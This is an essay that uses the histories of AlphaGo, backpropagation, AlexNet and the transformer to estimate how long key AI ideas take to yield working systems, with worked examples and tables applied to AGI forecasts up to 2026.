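AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs while running on a single machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors. A larger version, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, played Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. It won the formal games 5–0 and the faster, informal ones 3–2. No program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap before, and people had expected that to take at least ten more years. A later version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

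Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo with parts removed and rated the results on the Elo scale. Single-machine AlphaGo scored 2,890, the professional Fan Hui 2,908 and the best rival program 1,929. Without its value network, AlphaGo scored 2,416, about 490 points above the rival and about 490 below Fan Hui. With a gap of that size, the stronger side wins about 94 per cent of games. The comparison with Fan Hui is rough, because the programs had five seconds a move and his games were slower. DeepMind could have overtaken every other program without the value network, but probably couldn't have beaten a professional, so whether the network was a key idea depends on which of these counts as the milestone.

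### The age of the parts

The table gives the publication year of each part of AlphaGo, or of an early version of that part. The dates between 1992 and 2012 come from the earliest relevant work that Silver and colleagues cite, so one or two may be a little late.

| Part | Published | Age in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Network of threshold units | 1943 | 73 |
| Mathematics of backpropagation | 1970 | 46 |
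| Learning method behind the self-play step | 1992 | 24 |
| Neural network that judges Go positions (small boards) | 1994 | 22 |
| Choosing moves by playing games out at random | 1996 | 20 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | 10 |
| Neural network that predicts expert Go moves | 2008 | 8 |
| Very large, deep image network (AlexNet) | 2012 | 4 |
| Deep network that predicts expert Go moves | 2014 | 2 |

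The 73 years consist of 27 years until the mathematics of backpropagation, 22 more until the learning method for self-play, 14 until Monte Carlo tree search, 6 until AlexNet and 4 until AlphaGo's victory over Lee. If tree search was the last key idea, it took 63 years for all the key ideas to appear and 10 more to develop the system. If deep networks only became a usable idea with AlexNet, development took 4 years.

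I lean towards the shorter figure because two groups independently trained deep Go networks within about two years of AlexNet, which suggests the step was fairly obvious by then.

 The choice between 10 and 4 matters less than the gap between either of them and 73.

### Faster computers

The pioneers were right that they lacked the programs, but they also could not have run a finished AlphaGo. Its policy network had about 3.9 million weights, or about 16 megabytes at four bytes each. According to Brooks, computers in 1955 had at most a few tens of kilobytes of memory, so the weights alone would have filled the largest several hundred times over. Turing's 125 megabytes would have easily held both of AlphaGo's main networks.

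He was much further off about speed, at least for Go. One pass through the policy network takes about 1.4 billion multiplications, because nearly every weight applies at each of the board's 361 points. Silver and colleagues report that a pass took about 5 milliseconds. At 10,000 multiplications a second, a generous assumption for the mid-1950s, it would take 39 hours, about thirty million times as long. Training on the human games took 340 million steps, each with at least one pass, and at that speed would have lasted more than a million years.

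The wait for hardware therefore overlapped with the wait for ideas. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks for a total of about 29 days on 50 graphics processors. If the computing speed a given sum buys doubles roughly every two years, the same training ten years earlier would have cost as much as 1,600 of those processors, which a large company could perhaps have afforded. Twenty years earlier it would have cost as much as about 51,000. So even if every idea had been published by 1955, AlphaGo probably couldn't have been built until the 2000s. A forecaster who subtracts the waits for ideas from the 73 years may therefore get too short an estimate of the time a system would have needed.

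Better methods also reduce the need for hardware. In May 2017, AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. According to Andy Okun, who reported from the match, this version used a tenth of the computation of the one that beat Lee.

### What the 73 years can stand for

The 1943 idea was far from complete, so the full 73-year interval suits a forecaster who thinks that today's researchers, like McCulloch and Pitts then, have only a first sketch of how intelligence works. Counting from 2026, that gives 2099. A forecaster who thinks AGI today is more like Go in 2006, when most of the methods were known, should add 10 years and get 2036. If it is more like Go in 2012, adding 4 years gives 2030. These dates apply the Go intervals to AGI without correcting for the differences between the two.

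Anyone who uses the full 73 years should be able to name something missing today that is as basic as a learning rule was in 1943. The silly mistakes AI systems still make aren't enough, since AlphaGo's predecessors also made plenty in 2012. A forecaster who agrees with Byrnes that AGI needs a more brain-like method has a better case for using the full interval, although even Byrnes expects a short development time once the method appears.

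If present computers are sufficient for AGI, leaving out the wait for hardware makes the estimate much shorter. The length of the wait for data depended partly on luck, because DeepMind needed game records that existed only because people had played Go online for fun. Self-play then supplied the rest of the data in unlimited quantities, which is possible only for tasks that a computer can simulate.

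Accounting for the number of researchers also shortens the estimate. For decades hardly anyone worked on neural networks for Go, and DeepMind's team was small by the standards of today's laboratories, with twenty authors on the Nature paper. Course notes from the University of Alberta date the company's founding to 2010 and its work on predicting expert moves to 2014, the year Google bought it, reportedly for more than $500 million. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in 2015.

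Selection is also a problem, because people paired the 1943 paper with AlphaGo after AlphaGo had won. The paper is an ancestor of every neural network, including those not yet built, so it could also be paired with AGI. That interval has already lasted 83 years and has not ended.

### Is Go a fair end point?

Go was arguably a serious test. Researchers had long regarded it as one of AI's grand challenges, and DeepMind trained the networks with general-purpose methods, whereas Deep Blue's programmers had written its scoring formula by hand. The networks still had some expert help, because they received 48 or 49 layers of information about each position, including how many stones a move would capture and whether it would win a "ladder", a common tactical sequence. A version of the policy network with only the four simplest layers predicted 49.2 per cent of moves, while the same design with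 20 layers predicted 55.8 per cent.

However, Go is unusually well suited to computers. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and the winner is never in dispute. A program can therefore play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Most intellectual work doesn't allow this kind of practice. If each of the 30 million games used to train the value network had been a real-world trial lasting a day, and a laboratory could run a thousand at once, collecting the results would have taken 82 years. For tasks that computers can't simulate, 73 years might be too short an estimate, unless a system can learn them from written records or needs far fewer trials.

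Other end points are just as defensible. TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing itself, reached a very high level by 1994, which makes the interval 51 years. Stopping at AlexNet gives 69 years, and stopping at Fan Hui's defeat gives 72. Go has several international titles and no single champion, so the nearest equivalent to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov is probably AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie, which gives 74 years. Stopping at ChatGPT gives 79.

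The choice of end point therefore changes the interval by at most 28 years, whereas moving the starting point from the threshold unit to AlexNet shortens it by 69 years, because so much of what AlphaGo needed was developed late in the period.

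## From backpropagation to AlexNet, 1970 to 2012

Among the developments after 1943 that AlphaGo needed, backpropagation is the one forecasters most often use as a separate starting point. They usually count 42 years, from 1970 to AlexNet in 2012. Backpropagation was close to its modern form from the start, whereas McCulloch and Pitts had left most of the work to others. The interval is therefore a good case for studying how long a correct idea can go without a big success, and why.

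### Backpropagation on a small network

A simple example is a network with one input, two middle units (A and B) and one output unit. The network multiplies the input, 2, by a weight of 0.5 to get A's value, 1, and by a weight of 0.25 to get B's value, 0.5. The output unit multiplies A's value by 0.8 and B's by −0.6 and adds the results, which gives 0.5. The correct answer is 1, so the output is 0.5 too low.

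A and B also replace any negative total with zero. That changes nothing here, but without some rule of this kind, two layers could compute only what one layer can.

We define the error as half the square of the gap, or 0.125. For each weight, we want the slope of the error, which is how fast the error changes as the weight increases. The calculation starts at the output, where the slope is the output minus the correct answer, −0.5. The weight from A multiplies 1, so its slope is −0.5 × 1 = −0.5. The weight from B multiplies 0.5, so its slope is −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25.

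The next step goes back a layer. A affects the output through a weight of 0.8, so the slope for A's value is −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4. B affects the output through a weight of −0.6, so its slope is +0.3. Multiplying both by the input, 2, gives the slopes for the first-layer weights, −0.8 and +0.6. The last step is to move every weight against its slope by a small fraction of that slope, here a tenth.

| Weight | Before | Slope of the error | After |
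|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.58 |
| Input to B | 0.25 | +0.6 | 0.19 |
| A to output | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.85 |
| B to output | −0.6 | −0.25 | −0.575 |

With the new weights, the output is 0.77, and the gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.23. The weight from the input to B went down even though the output was too low, because B lowers the output, an effect that can't be seen from the first layer alone.

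A deeper network repeats the same multiplication at each layer, following the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz published in 1676, according to Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022). Backpropagation applies the chain rule efficiently by calculating each slope once and reusing it in the calculations for earlier layers.

One way to train a network without backpropagation is to change one weight slightly, run the network again to see whether the error fell, and repeat this for every other weight. For AlexNet's 60 million weights, each update would take 60 million runs. Backpropagation replaces these with one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary run, according to *Who invented backpropagation?*, a chronology of the rival claims. AlexNet took less than a week to train. Testing one weight at a time would have taken more than 400,000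 years, so backpropagation clearly counts as a key idea.

### Who published it first

Schmidhuber credits the first publication to Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student studying how rounding errors build up in a calculation. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, reports that Linnainmaa recalled having the idea in a Copenhagen park in 1970. Griewank adds that several people in various fields have suggested the same technique since at least the late 1960s.

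An essay on the *backstory of backpropagation* gives Linnainmaa less credit, describing his claim as "priority but no paternity". His 1970 master's thesis was in Finnish, and the essay treats it as unpublished. His 1976 paper in English had no influence on neural networks.

An earlier candidate is Henry Kelley's 1960 work in control theory (the mathematics of steering a system such as a rocket), which passed slopes back from each stage of a process to the one before. Schmidhuber calls it only a precursor because it made no provision for links that skip a stage. But according to the essay, control theorists of the 1950s already had a method that was a small step away from backpropagation.

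Paul Werbos was the first to connect backpropagation with neural networks. He worked it out in 1971 and discussed it briefly in his 1974 thesis, but could not get it published until about 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun published related work in 1985. The famous paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams followed in 1986.

In a statement printed by Synced (2020), Hinton said that Rumelhart had invented backpropagation independently, long after people in other fields, and that the group had failed to cite them because it didn't know the history. Hinton doesn't claim the invention himself, but he does claim to have clearly demonstrated that the method could learn interesting internal representations, meaning useful features in the middle layers that nobody had specified. He thinks this made it popular. The survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) also traces the method's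 popularity mainly to the 1986 work.

Schmidhuber accepts that the experiments were useful but objects strongly to the missing citations. He acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, since his history features his own team prominently. He and the others largely agree on the main dates, so a forecaster can ignore their dispute over credit.

| Starting point | Year | Years to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
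| Kelley's precursor | 1960 | 52 |
| Linnainmaa's thesis | 1970 | 42 |
| Linnainmaa's paper in English | 1976 | 36 |
| Werbos's proposal for neural networks | 1982 | 30 |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | 1986 | 26 |
| LeCun's digit reader | 1989 | 23 |

The 26 years from 1986 to 2012 are a better basis for forecasting AGI than the 42 years from 1970. The longer figure follows the rule of counting from the first full statement of a method, but the 16-year difference mostly reflects how slowly backpropagation spread between fields. In 1975, someone who wanted to train a neural network would have had to find the method in a Finnish thesis about rounding errors. A delay like this should be much shorter now that so many researchers are looking for methods to borrow.

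The repeated discoveries also suggest that no single inventor mattered much to the timing. If Linnainmaa had not found the method, Werbos would still have had it a year later.

### AlexNet's design and its result

In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It was the first real-world use of a network trained from end to end with backpropagation, according to Chameleon's *Reproducing “Deep Neural Nets”* (2023), a teaching exercise based on a later re-creation of the network. In some earlier networks, people had set some of the weights by hand.

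LeCun's network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. A filter that detects a vertical edge in one corner can therefore detect one anywhere else. Kunihiko Fukushima had introduced the basic layout in 1979.

AlexNet has the same kind of design. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, built it with his fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Hinton. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, reprinted in 2017), describes five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, with 650,000 units and 60 million weights in all. The first layer has 96 filters of 363 weights each, or about 35,000 weights. It would need about 44 billion if each of its units had a separate weight for every number in the image.

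They trained it on 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days and went through the whole set about 90 times. It ran on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video game graphics, with 3 gigabytes of memory each. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house.

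The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection also used for an annual contest. Programs made five guesses for each picture, and an error meant that all five were wrong. In 2012 the Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up had 26.2. The Toronto entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also been trained on extra pictures from the full collection. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, which would still have won.

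AlexNet's victory came in 2012, though some accounts date it to 2011. The contest closed on 30 September 2012, and Krizhevsky presented the results in Florence that October. DanNet, another convolutional network trained on GPUs, won contests in 2011. Dan Cireşan and his colleagues built it in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, and it recognized traffic signs better than people did. Schmidhuber's dated list has two DanNet wins in 2011, for Chinese handwriting in May and traffic signs in August, and two more in March and September 2012, whereas Hsu puts four wins in 2011.

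A forecaster who ends the interval at DanNet, the first deep network to win an international image contest, therefore gets 41 years instead of 42, or 25 instead of 26. According to Hsu, DanNet's wins were on smaller datasets and didn't change the minds of computer vision researchers. AlexNet did change their minds. Almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before it, and almost all did afterwards.

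Choosing a different endpoint changes the interval much more. By the mid-1990s banks were processing cheques with LeCun's technology, and at one point it read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. If a useful commercial product counts as a working system, backpropagation took only about a decade from 1986. The 26 years from 1986 to 2012 are how long it took to do a harder task, telling a thousand kinds of object apart in ordinary photographs.

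### Computers and pictures

According to Understanding AI, AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks of the 1990s. The obvious difference is size. A network LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet.

Training the 1989 digit reader took tens of billions of arithmetic operations and three days on a workstation. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives a figure of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations for training AlexNet, roughly ten million times as many. The same workstation would have needed tens of thousands of years to do that.

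A richer laboratory could have used a bigger machine before 2012, but computing was more expensive then. Schmidhuber estimates that it became about a thousand times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, and about a million times cheaper between the early 1990s and 2022, which is roughly a factor of ten every five years in both periods. At that rate, the computing power of AlexNet's two cards would have cost as much in 2002 as 200 such cards did in 2012. In 1992 it would have cost as much as 20,000 cards, and in 1986 as much as about 300,000. A large company could have paid the 2002 price if it had seen a reason to, but hardly anyone could have paid the 1986 price.

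Graphics cards made the necessary computing affordable for a student. In 2006 Nvidia, which made AlexNet's cards, announced CUDA, a system for running non-graphics programs on them. According to Understanding AI, this made AlexNet's training hundreds of times faster. Without the speed-up, training would have taken about three years instead of five or six days, and Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining his network.

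Large collections of labelled images came later still. Until shortly before AlexNet, collections usually held tens of thousands of pictures, and large networks memorise a collection of that size. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, started ImageNet in 2006 or 2007. She took her categories from a database of English words and found candidate pictures on the web. She first planned to have students check them, but she and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that this would take over 18 years. They instead used workers on Mechanical Turk, a website Amazon had recently launched where people do small tasks for small payments. The job took two years, with three people looking at each of 14 million pictures.

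ImageNet was ready in 2009, three years before AlexNet. In the reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call the dataset "the essential missing ingredient". It could hardly have been built affordably much earlier, because it relied on the web for pictures and on Mechanical Turk for labour. This case alone does not show whether datasets usually determine when breakthroughs happen.

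### How much came from better training methods

Researchers in the 1980s found networks with many layers very hard to train, and many concluded that backpropagation couldn't train them from random starting weights. One reason, shown in the worked example, is that each step back through a layer multiplies the slope by another number. If that number is typically 0.25, seven layers shrink the slope to about 0.00006 of its original size, and the weights in the early layers barely change.

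The units of the time made this worse because their output levelled off for large inputs, where the slope is close to zero. AlexNet used the rule from the worked example, which passes positive totals through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a test, a smaller network with this rule reached the same accuracy on the training pictures six times faster than one with the older units. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks without it. But according to Schmidhuber, Fukushima had introduced units of this kind in 1969, so the technique was available throughout the 42 years.

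Krizhevsky also had to keep AlexNet from memorising its training pictures. He took shifted and mirrored crops of each one, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the crops were very similar. He also used dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in a layer each time the network sees a training picture, so that no unit can rely too much on any other. The name "dropout" was new in 2012, but Schmidhuber traces a version of the method to 1990.

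In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy measured how much such methods would have helped in 1989. He rebuilt LeCun's digit reader from the published description. The original images seem to be lost, so he took similar ones from a later collection and shrank them to the old size. His copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

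Karpathy then added modern methods one at a time. A different measure of error and a newer way of adjusting the weights reduced the number of mistakes to 72. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel reduced it to 43, and adding dropout and the simpler units reduced it to 32. He also trained the old network on about seven times as many images, and finally combined the larger dataset with the modern methods.

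| Mistakes on 2,007 digits | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Later methods | 32 | 24 |

How much of the improvement is credited to each change depends on which comes first. The methods remove 50 mistakes if they come first and 30 if the extra images are already there, an average of 40. The images remove 28 if they come first and 8 if they come second, an average of 18. By these averages over both orders, which statisticians call Shapley values, the methods account for about 70 per cent of the improvement.

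Karpathy's experiment used a tiny network and an easy task, so it is limited evidence that poor methods were the main obstacle. Its sevenfold increase in images was also small compared with the jump from earlier collections to ImageNet. Erdil and Besiroglu say the newer methods improved results without extra compute. That is true of running the finished network, as in Chameleon's exercise, but training took nearly four times as long, so LeCun's three days would have become almost twelve. Karpathy also ran out of easy improvements and concluded that in 1989 he would have needed a bigger computer to go much further.

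Erdil and Besiroglu, researchers at the forecasting organisation Epoch, applied the same kind of averaging to progress on ImageNet. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a later network, they attribute 65 per cent of the improvement to better methods and 35 per cent to more compute. For the largest model they compared with AlexNet, the shares are 42 per cent for methods, 44 for compute and 15 for data. They estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months, with a range of 4 to 25 months. All of this progress came after 2012, so it can't explain the decades before, but it shows how quickly methods improved once many people had the hardware and pictures to test them.

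### Whether disbelief cost years

Hinton, LeCun and a few others kept working on neural networks when most of the field did not. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators around 2012 on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. A mentor told Li that she had taken ImageNet "way too far". Hinton told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia graphics cards, then asked the company for a free one, and it refused. One might conclude that deep learning would have arrived much sooner if people had believed in it.

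In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern Branwen argues that a method that learns everything from examples does worst when examples and computers are scarce, because rival methods can make up the shortage by building in what people already know. The method therefore loses the early comparisons and then its funding. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but nobody tries the method again on a larger scale because it has a record of failure. This continues until someone with almost no money can try hundreds of variations on a single graphics card and beat everyone else.

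Gwern thinks that inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference, because no networks were large enough to benefit, and that having convolution in the 1970s would have helped only a little. He thinks neural-network researchers always had plenty of ideas but no way to tell the good ones from the bad.

He concedes that, with the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive demonstrations years earlier on existing supercomputers. But finding those techniques would have required many failed experiments on the same machines, and nobody would have paid for that.

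Karpathy's timings give this some support. At three days a run, one workstation could test about 120 variations a year, whereas his laptop could test 350,000. Later ImageNet results also fit. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study by Hernandez and Brown in which newer methods matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute. If computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, that reduction is equivalent to about eight years of falling prices, so someone with those methods and the ImageNet pictures could have matched AlexNet for the same money in about 2004. But nobody had the methods then, and people found them by experimenting on hardware that only became cheap later.

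Disbelief in deep networks probably delayed AlexNet by a year or two after programmable graphics cards and ImageNet were both available. AlexNet appeared three years after that point, and Krizhevsky needed one of those years for tuning. No team entered a deep network in the first two ImageNet contests, and the winners used support vector machines, a rival method that many researchers found more elegant.

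Disbelief in large networks may have caused a longer delay before that, because people who believed in them would have paid for computers and pictures sooner. If a company had bought 200 cards' worth of computing in 2002 and paid for the labelling, AlexNet might have arrived ten years early. A much earlier date is hard to justify, because the price rises tenfold for every five years further back. Ten years is therefore a generous estimate of the delay caused by disbelief, and the other 16 of the 26 years would have passed anyway.

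One weakness of Gwern's account is that it attributes nearly all neglect to weak computers, so no amount of neglect could count against it. The conference that turned down LeCun's paper objected to the kind of method, even though the hardware was good enough by then. Still, the sceptics had reasons for doubt. Hsu writes that neural networks could not consistently beat other methods until they had GPUs and web-scale data. One reader of Understanding AI's article commented that the parts of AlexNet didn't work until somebody combined them.

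### Using the interval for AGI

Backpropagation in 1970 was a far more complete idea than the 1943 model had been. Nobody had yet applied it to neural networks or devised the convolutional layout, but by 1989 LeCun was using it to train convolutional networks. The 23 years from then to AlexNet were mostly a wait for hardware and data, though techniques also improved somewhat. For a forecaster who thinks AGI faces no such wait, the comparable interval is the three years from ImageNet to AlexNet, not 23, 26 or 42 years.

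Correcting for the small number of researchers shortens the estimate less here than one might expect, because the correction applies only to the part of the interval that people spent on research. Three people in a small field built AlexNet, but more researchers in 1995 would not have made chips cheaper or put more photographs on the web.

An interval that ends with AlexNet is too short to use for AGI. AlexNet sorted photographs into categories, and even with five guesses per photograph, it got about one in seven wrong. Networks came close to human performance on still pictures only in 2015. Counting from 1986, that makes the interval 29 years, and it still covers only one narrow skill.

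Selection also makes this interval too short as an estimate, because backpropagation is on the list only because it succeeded. Schmidhuber mentions several training methods from the 1980s and 1990s that are closer to how a brain might learn. Researchers have recently taken a new interest in them, but none has replaced backpropagation. Some are over thirty years old and still have no end date to enter in a table.

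For the 26-year interval to apply today, someone must already have published the method that will lead to AGI, and it must look mediocre because nobody has tried it with enough compute or data. LLMs don't fit well, because the leading laboratories already believe in training them on a huge scale. Byrnes's brain-like method doesn't fit either, because on his account researchers haven't discovered it yet. A forecaster who relies on this interval should be able to name the neglected method and estimate how much more compute it needs.

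Suppose an AI method needs 10,000 times as much computing power as its supporters can afford in 2026. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, they will have to wait 20 years, until 2046. But if a company with a thousand times their budget adopts the method now, it will need only ten times as much as it can afford, and the wait will end in 2031. Hinton and LeCun had no such backer in the 1990s, so they had to wait for prices to fall.

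## From the transformer to today's language models, 2017 onwards

Eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, published the transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it built on the same design, in November 2022. Unlike deep networks in the 1990s, the transformer had backers from the start, so this case gives some idea of how fast a method can develop when rich companies take it up at once.

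### What the transformer changed

The best translation programs before 2017 were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. A recurrent network can't process the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth, so it makes poor use of a GPU, which is fast only when it can do thousands of multiplications at once. Information about the first word also has to survive 99 updates of the summary before it can affect the hundredth.

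Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the word-by-word reading and relied on attention, a calculation that compares every word with every other word in parallel. For each word, the network works out three lists of numbers. The key describes the word, the query describes what would be relevant to it, and the value holds the information that other words can use. In symbols,

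Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*,

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of all the words, and *d* is the length of each key.

This example uses the word "it" in "The kettle boiled dry because nobody was watching it", and only three of the other words. The network multiplies the query of "it" by each word's key, number by number, and adds up the products, which might give 24 for "kettle", 16 for "watching" and 8 for "nobody". Keys in the 2017 design have 64 numbers, so the network divides each total by √64, or 8, to get 3, 2 and 1. The softmax step raises *e* to each of these powers and scales the results to add up to 1, giving 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new description of "it" is then 67 per cent the value of "kettle", 24 per cent that of "watching" and 9 per cent that of "nobody".

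Backpropagation adjusts the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody has to write rules for handling pronouns. Vaswani and colleagues found two parts of their trained network that apparently linked "its" to what it referred to.

The larger network in "Attention Is All You Need", with 213 million weights, scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test that measures how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier result, from several networks combined, was 26.4. Training took three and a half days on eight GPUs and used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit of compute), less than a third of the compute used to train the previous best system.

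Much of the transformer's design came from earlier work. Attention dates from 2014, and *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the work of the next few years as mostly modifications and new applications. Nearly all of that work used attention alongside a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues also borrowed dropout, and when they removed it from their smaller network, the translation score fell by 1.2 points. Making eight attention comparisons per layer was one of their own contributions, and reducing the number to one lowered the score by 0.9 points.

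Language researchers adopted the transformer quickly. Two years after it was introduced, *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) described it as the state of the art for many mainstream language tasks. Backpropagation, by comparison, took 16 years to become well known in the field that needed it.

### From GPT-1 to reasoning models

OpenAI turned the transformer into a language model by training it to predict the next word of ordinary text, a simpler task than translation. The text already contains the right answers, so this training doesn't need people to label the data, as ImageNet did.

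OpenAI trained GPT-1 (2018) on about 7,000 unpublished books, then briefly retrained it for each new task. It beat the best published results on nine of twelve language tests. Two Google researchers had tried this two-stage method in 2015, and a system called ULMFiT had used it successfully early in 2018. Both used recurrent networks.

GPT-3 (2020) was about 1,500 times larger and could often do without the retraining. A user typed a few examples of a task, and the model continued the pattern. Given a few worked sums, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time, but five-digit numbers only about one time in ten.

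OpenAI then trained a successor of GPT-3 to hold conversations and released it as ChatGPT. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first of its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad with one attempt at each, compared with 12 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

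| System | Year | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Result that marked the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 213 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | Record in English–German translation |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | about 8 × 10¹⁹ | Records on 9 of 12 language tests |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | New tasks from a few examples |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | unpublished | unpublished | Use by the general public |
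| o1 | 2024 | unpublished | unpublished | Competition mathematics |

Training GPT-3 took nearly 14,000 times as much compute as training the 2017 translation model. The eight GPUs that Vaswani and colleagues used would have needed about 130 years to train GPT-3.

### Two shorter intervals inside the five years

ChatGPT also depended on a method that began with simulated robots. In June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a program from human preferences. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to give the preferred clips higher scores. If two clips score 2 and 1, for example, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73 per cent. The program then learns by trial and error to raise its score.

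Researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person choose the better of two video clips about 900 times, which took less than an hour. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, or for a helpful answer. Early in 2022 OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a model trained in this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

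"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (June 2017) used human feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. ChatGPT, which was also trained with human feedback, was released five years and five months later. For the first three of those years, no language model as capable as GPT-3 existed to apply the method to, so the comparable development time may be closer to two and a half years.

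The interval behind reasoning models is shorter still. In January 2022, researchers at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is shown worked solutions so that it writes out its own steps. This raised their largest model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 18 to 57 per cent. OpenAI previewed o1 two years and eight months later, after using reinforcement learning (training by reward and punishment) to make the steps longer and more reliable. The interval is seven years if a forecaster starts instead in 2017, when a group at DeepMind trained networks to write out the steps of algebra problems.

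Astral Codex Ten dates training from human preferences to 2022 and chain of thought to 2024, the years each led to a famous product. Using those as starting dates would make both intervals close to zero. Anyone who takes dates from a history of AI should check whether they mark an idea's publication or its success.

### Nineteen years, five years or unfinished

In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal published a neural network that predicted the next word from the words before it and learned a list of numbers to represent each word. Their larger experiment used about 14 million words of news and took three weeks on 40 processors. GPT-3 was trained on the same task with 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Someone who regards Bengio's network as the key idea, rather than the 2017 transformer, would count 19 years to ChatGPT instead of five.

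| Start | GPT-3, 2020 | ChatGPT, 2022 | o1, 2024 | AGI, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's language model, 2003 | 17 | 19 | 21 | more than 23 |
| Attention, 2014 | 6 | 8 | 10 | more than 12 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 3 | 5 | 7 | more than 9 |
| GPT-1, 2018 | 2 | 4 | 6 | more than 8 |

Counting from the last key idea to a stated bar, as for chess, gives four years to ChatGPT if combining the transformer with next-word training counts as a separate idea, and five if it doesn't. The 19-year figure is instead a fair measure of how long people had been training neural networks to predict words before the public noticed.

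Every case in the last column is unfinished. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so we know only that the interval from the transformer to AGI is longer than nine years. If LLMs can't become AGI, as some researchers believe, that interval will never end. Writing "9" beside the finished intervals of 42 and 73 years would wrongly imply that the transformer led to AGI in nine years.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of “AI”* (2025), Carlini wrote that LLMs might keep improving quickly or might stall. In five years they had gone from barely coherent paragraphs to mathematics at the level of early PhD students, so he could not guess what another five might bring. But he also thought that data, compute or funding might run out, or that the transformer might reach a hard limit, as support vector machines had.

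### What the best systems of late 2026 do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives software tasks to AI models and times human experts on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long experts take, that the model is expected to complete half the time. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), about two hours for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

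The last figure is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the newest models complete nearly every task in the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more. The human times are also partly guesses. One correction for this, in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), would lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, reducing 12 hours to about eight, though the true reduction could be between zero and 60 per cent.

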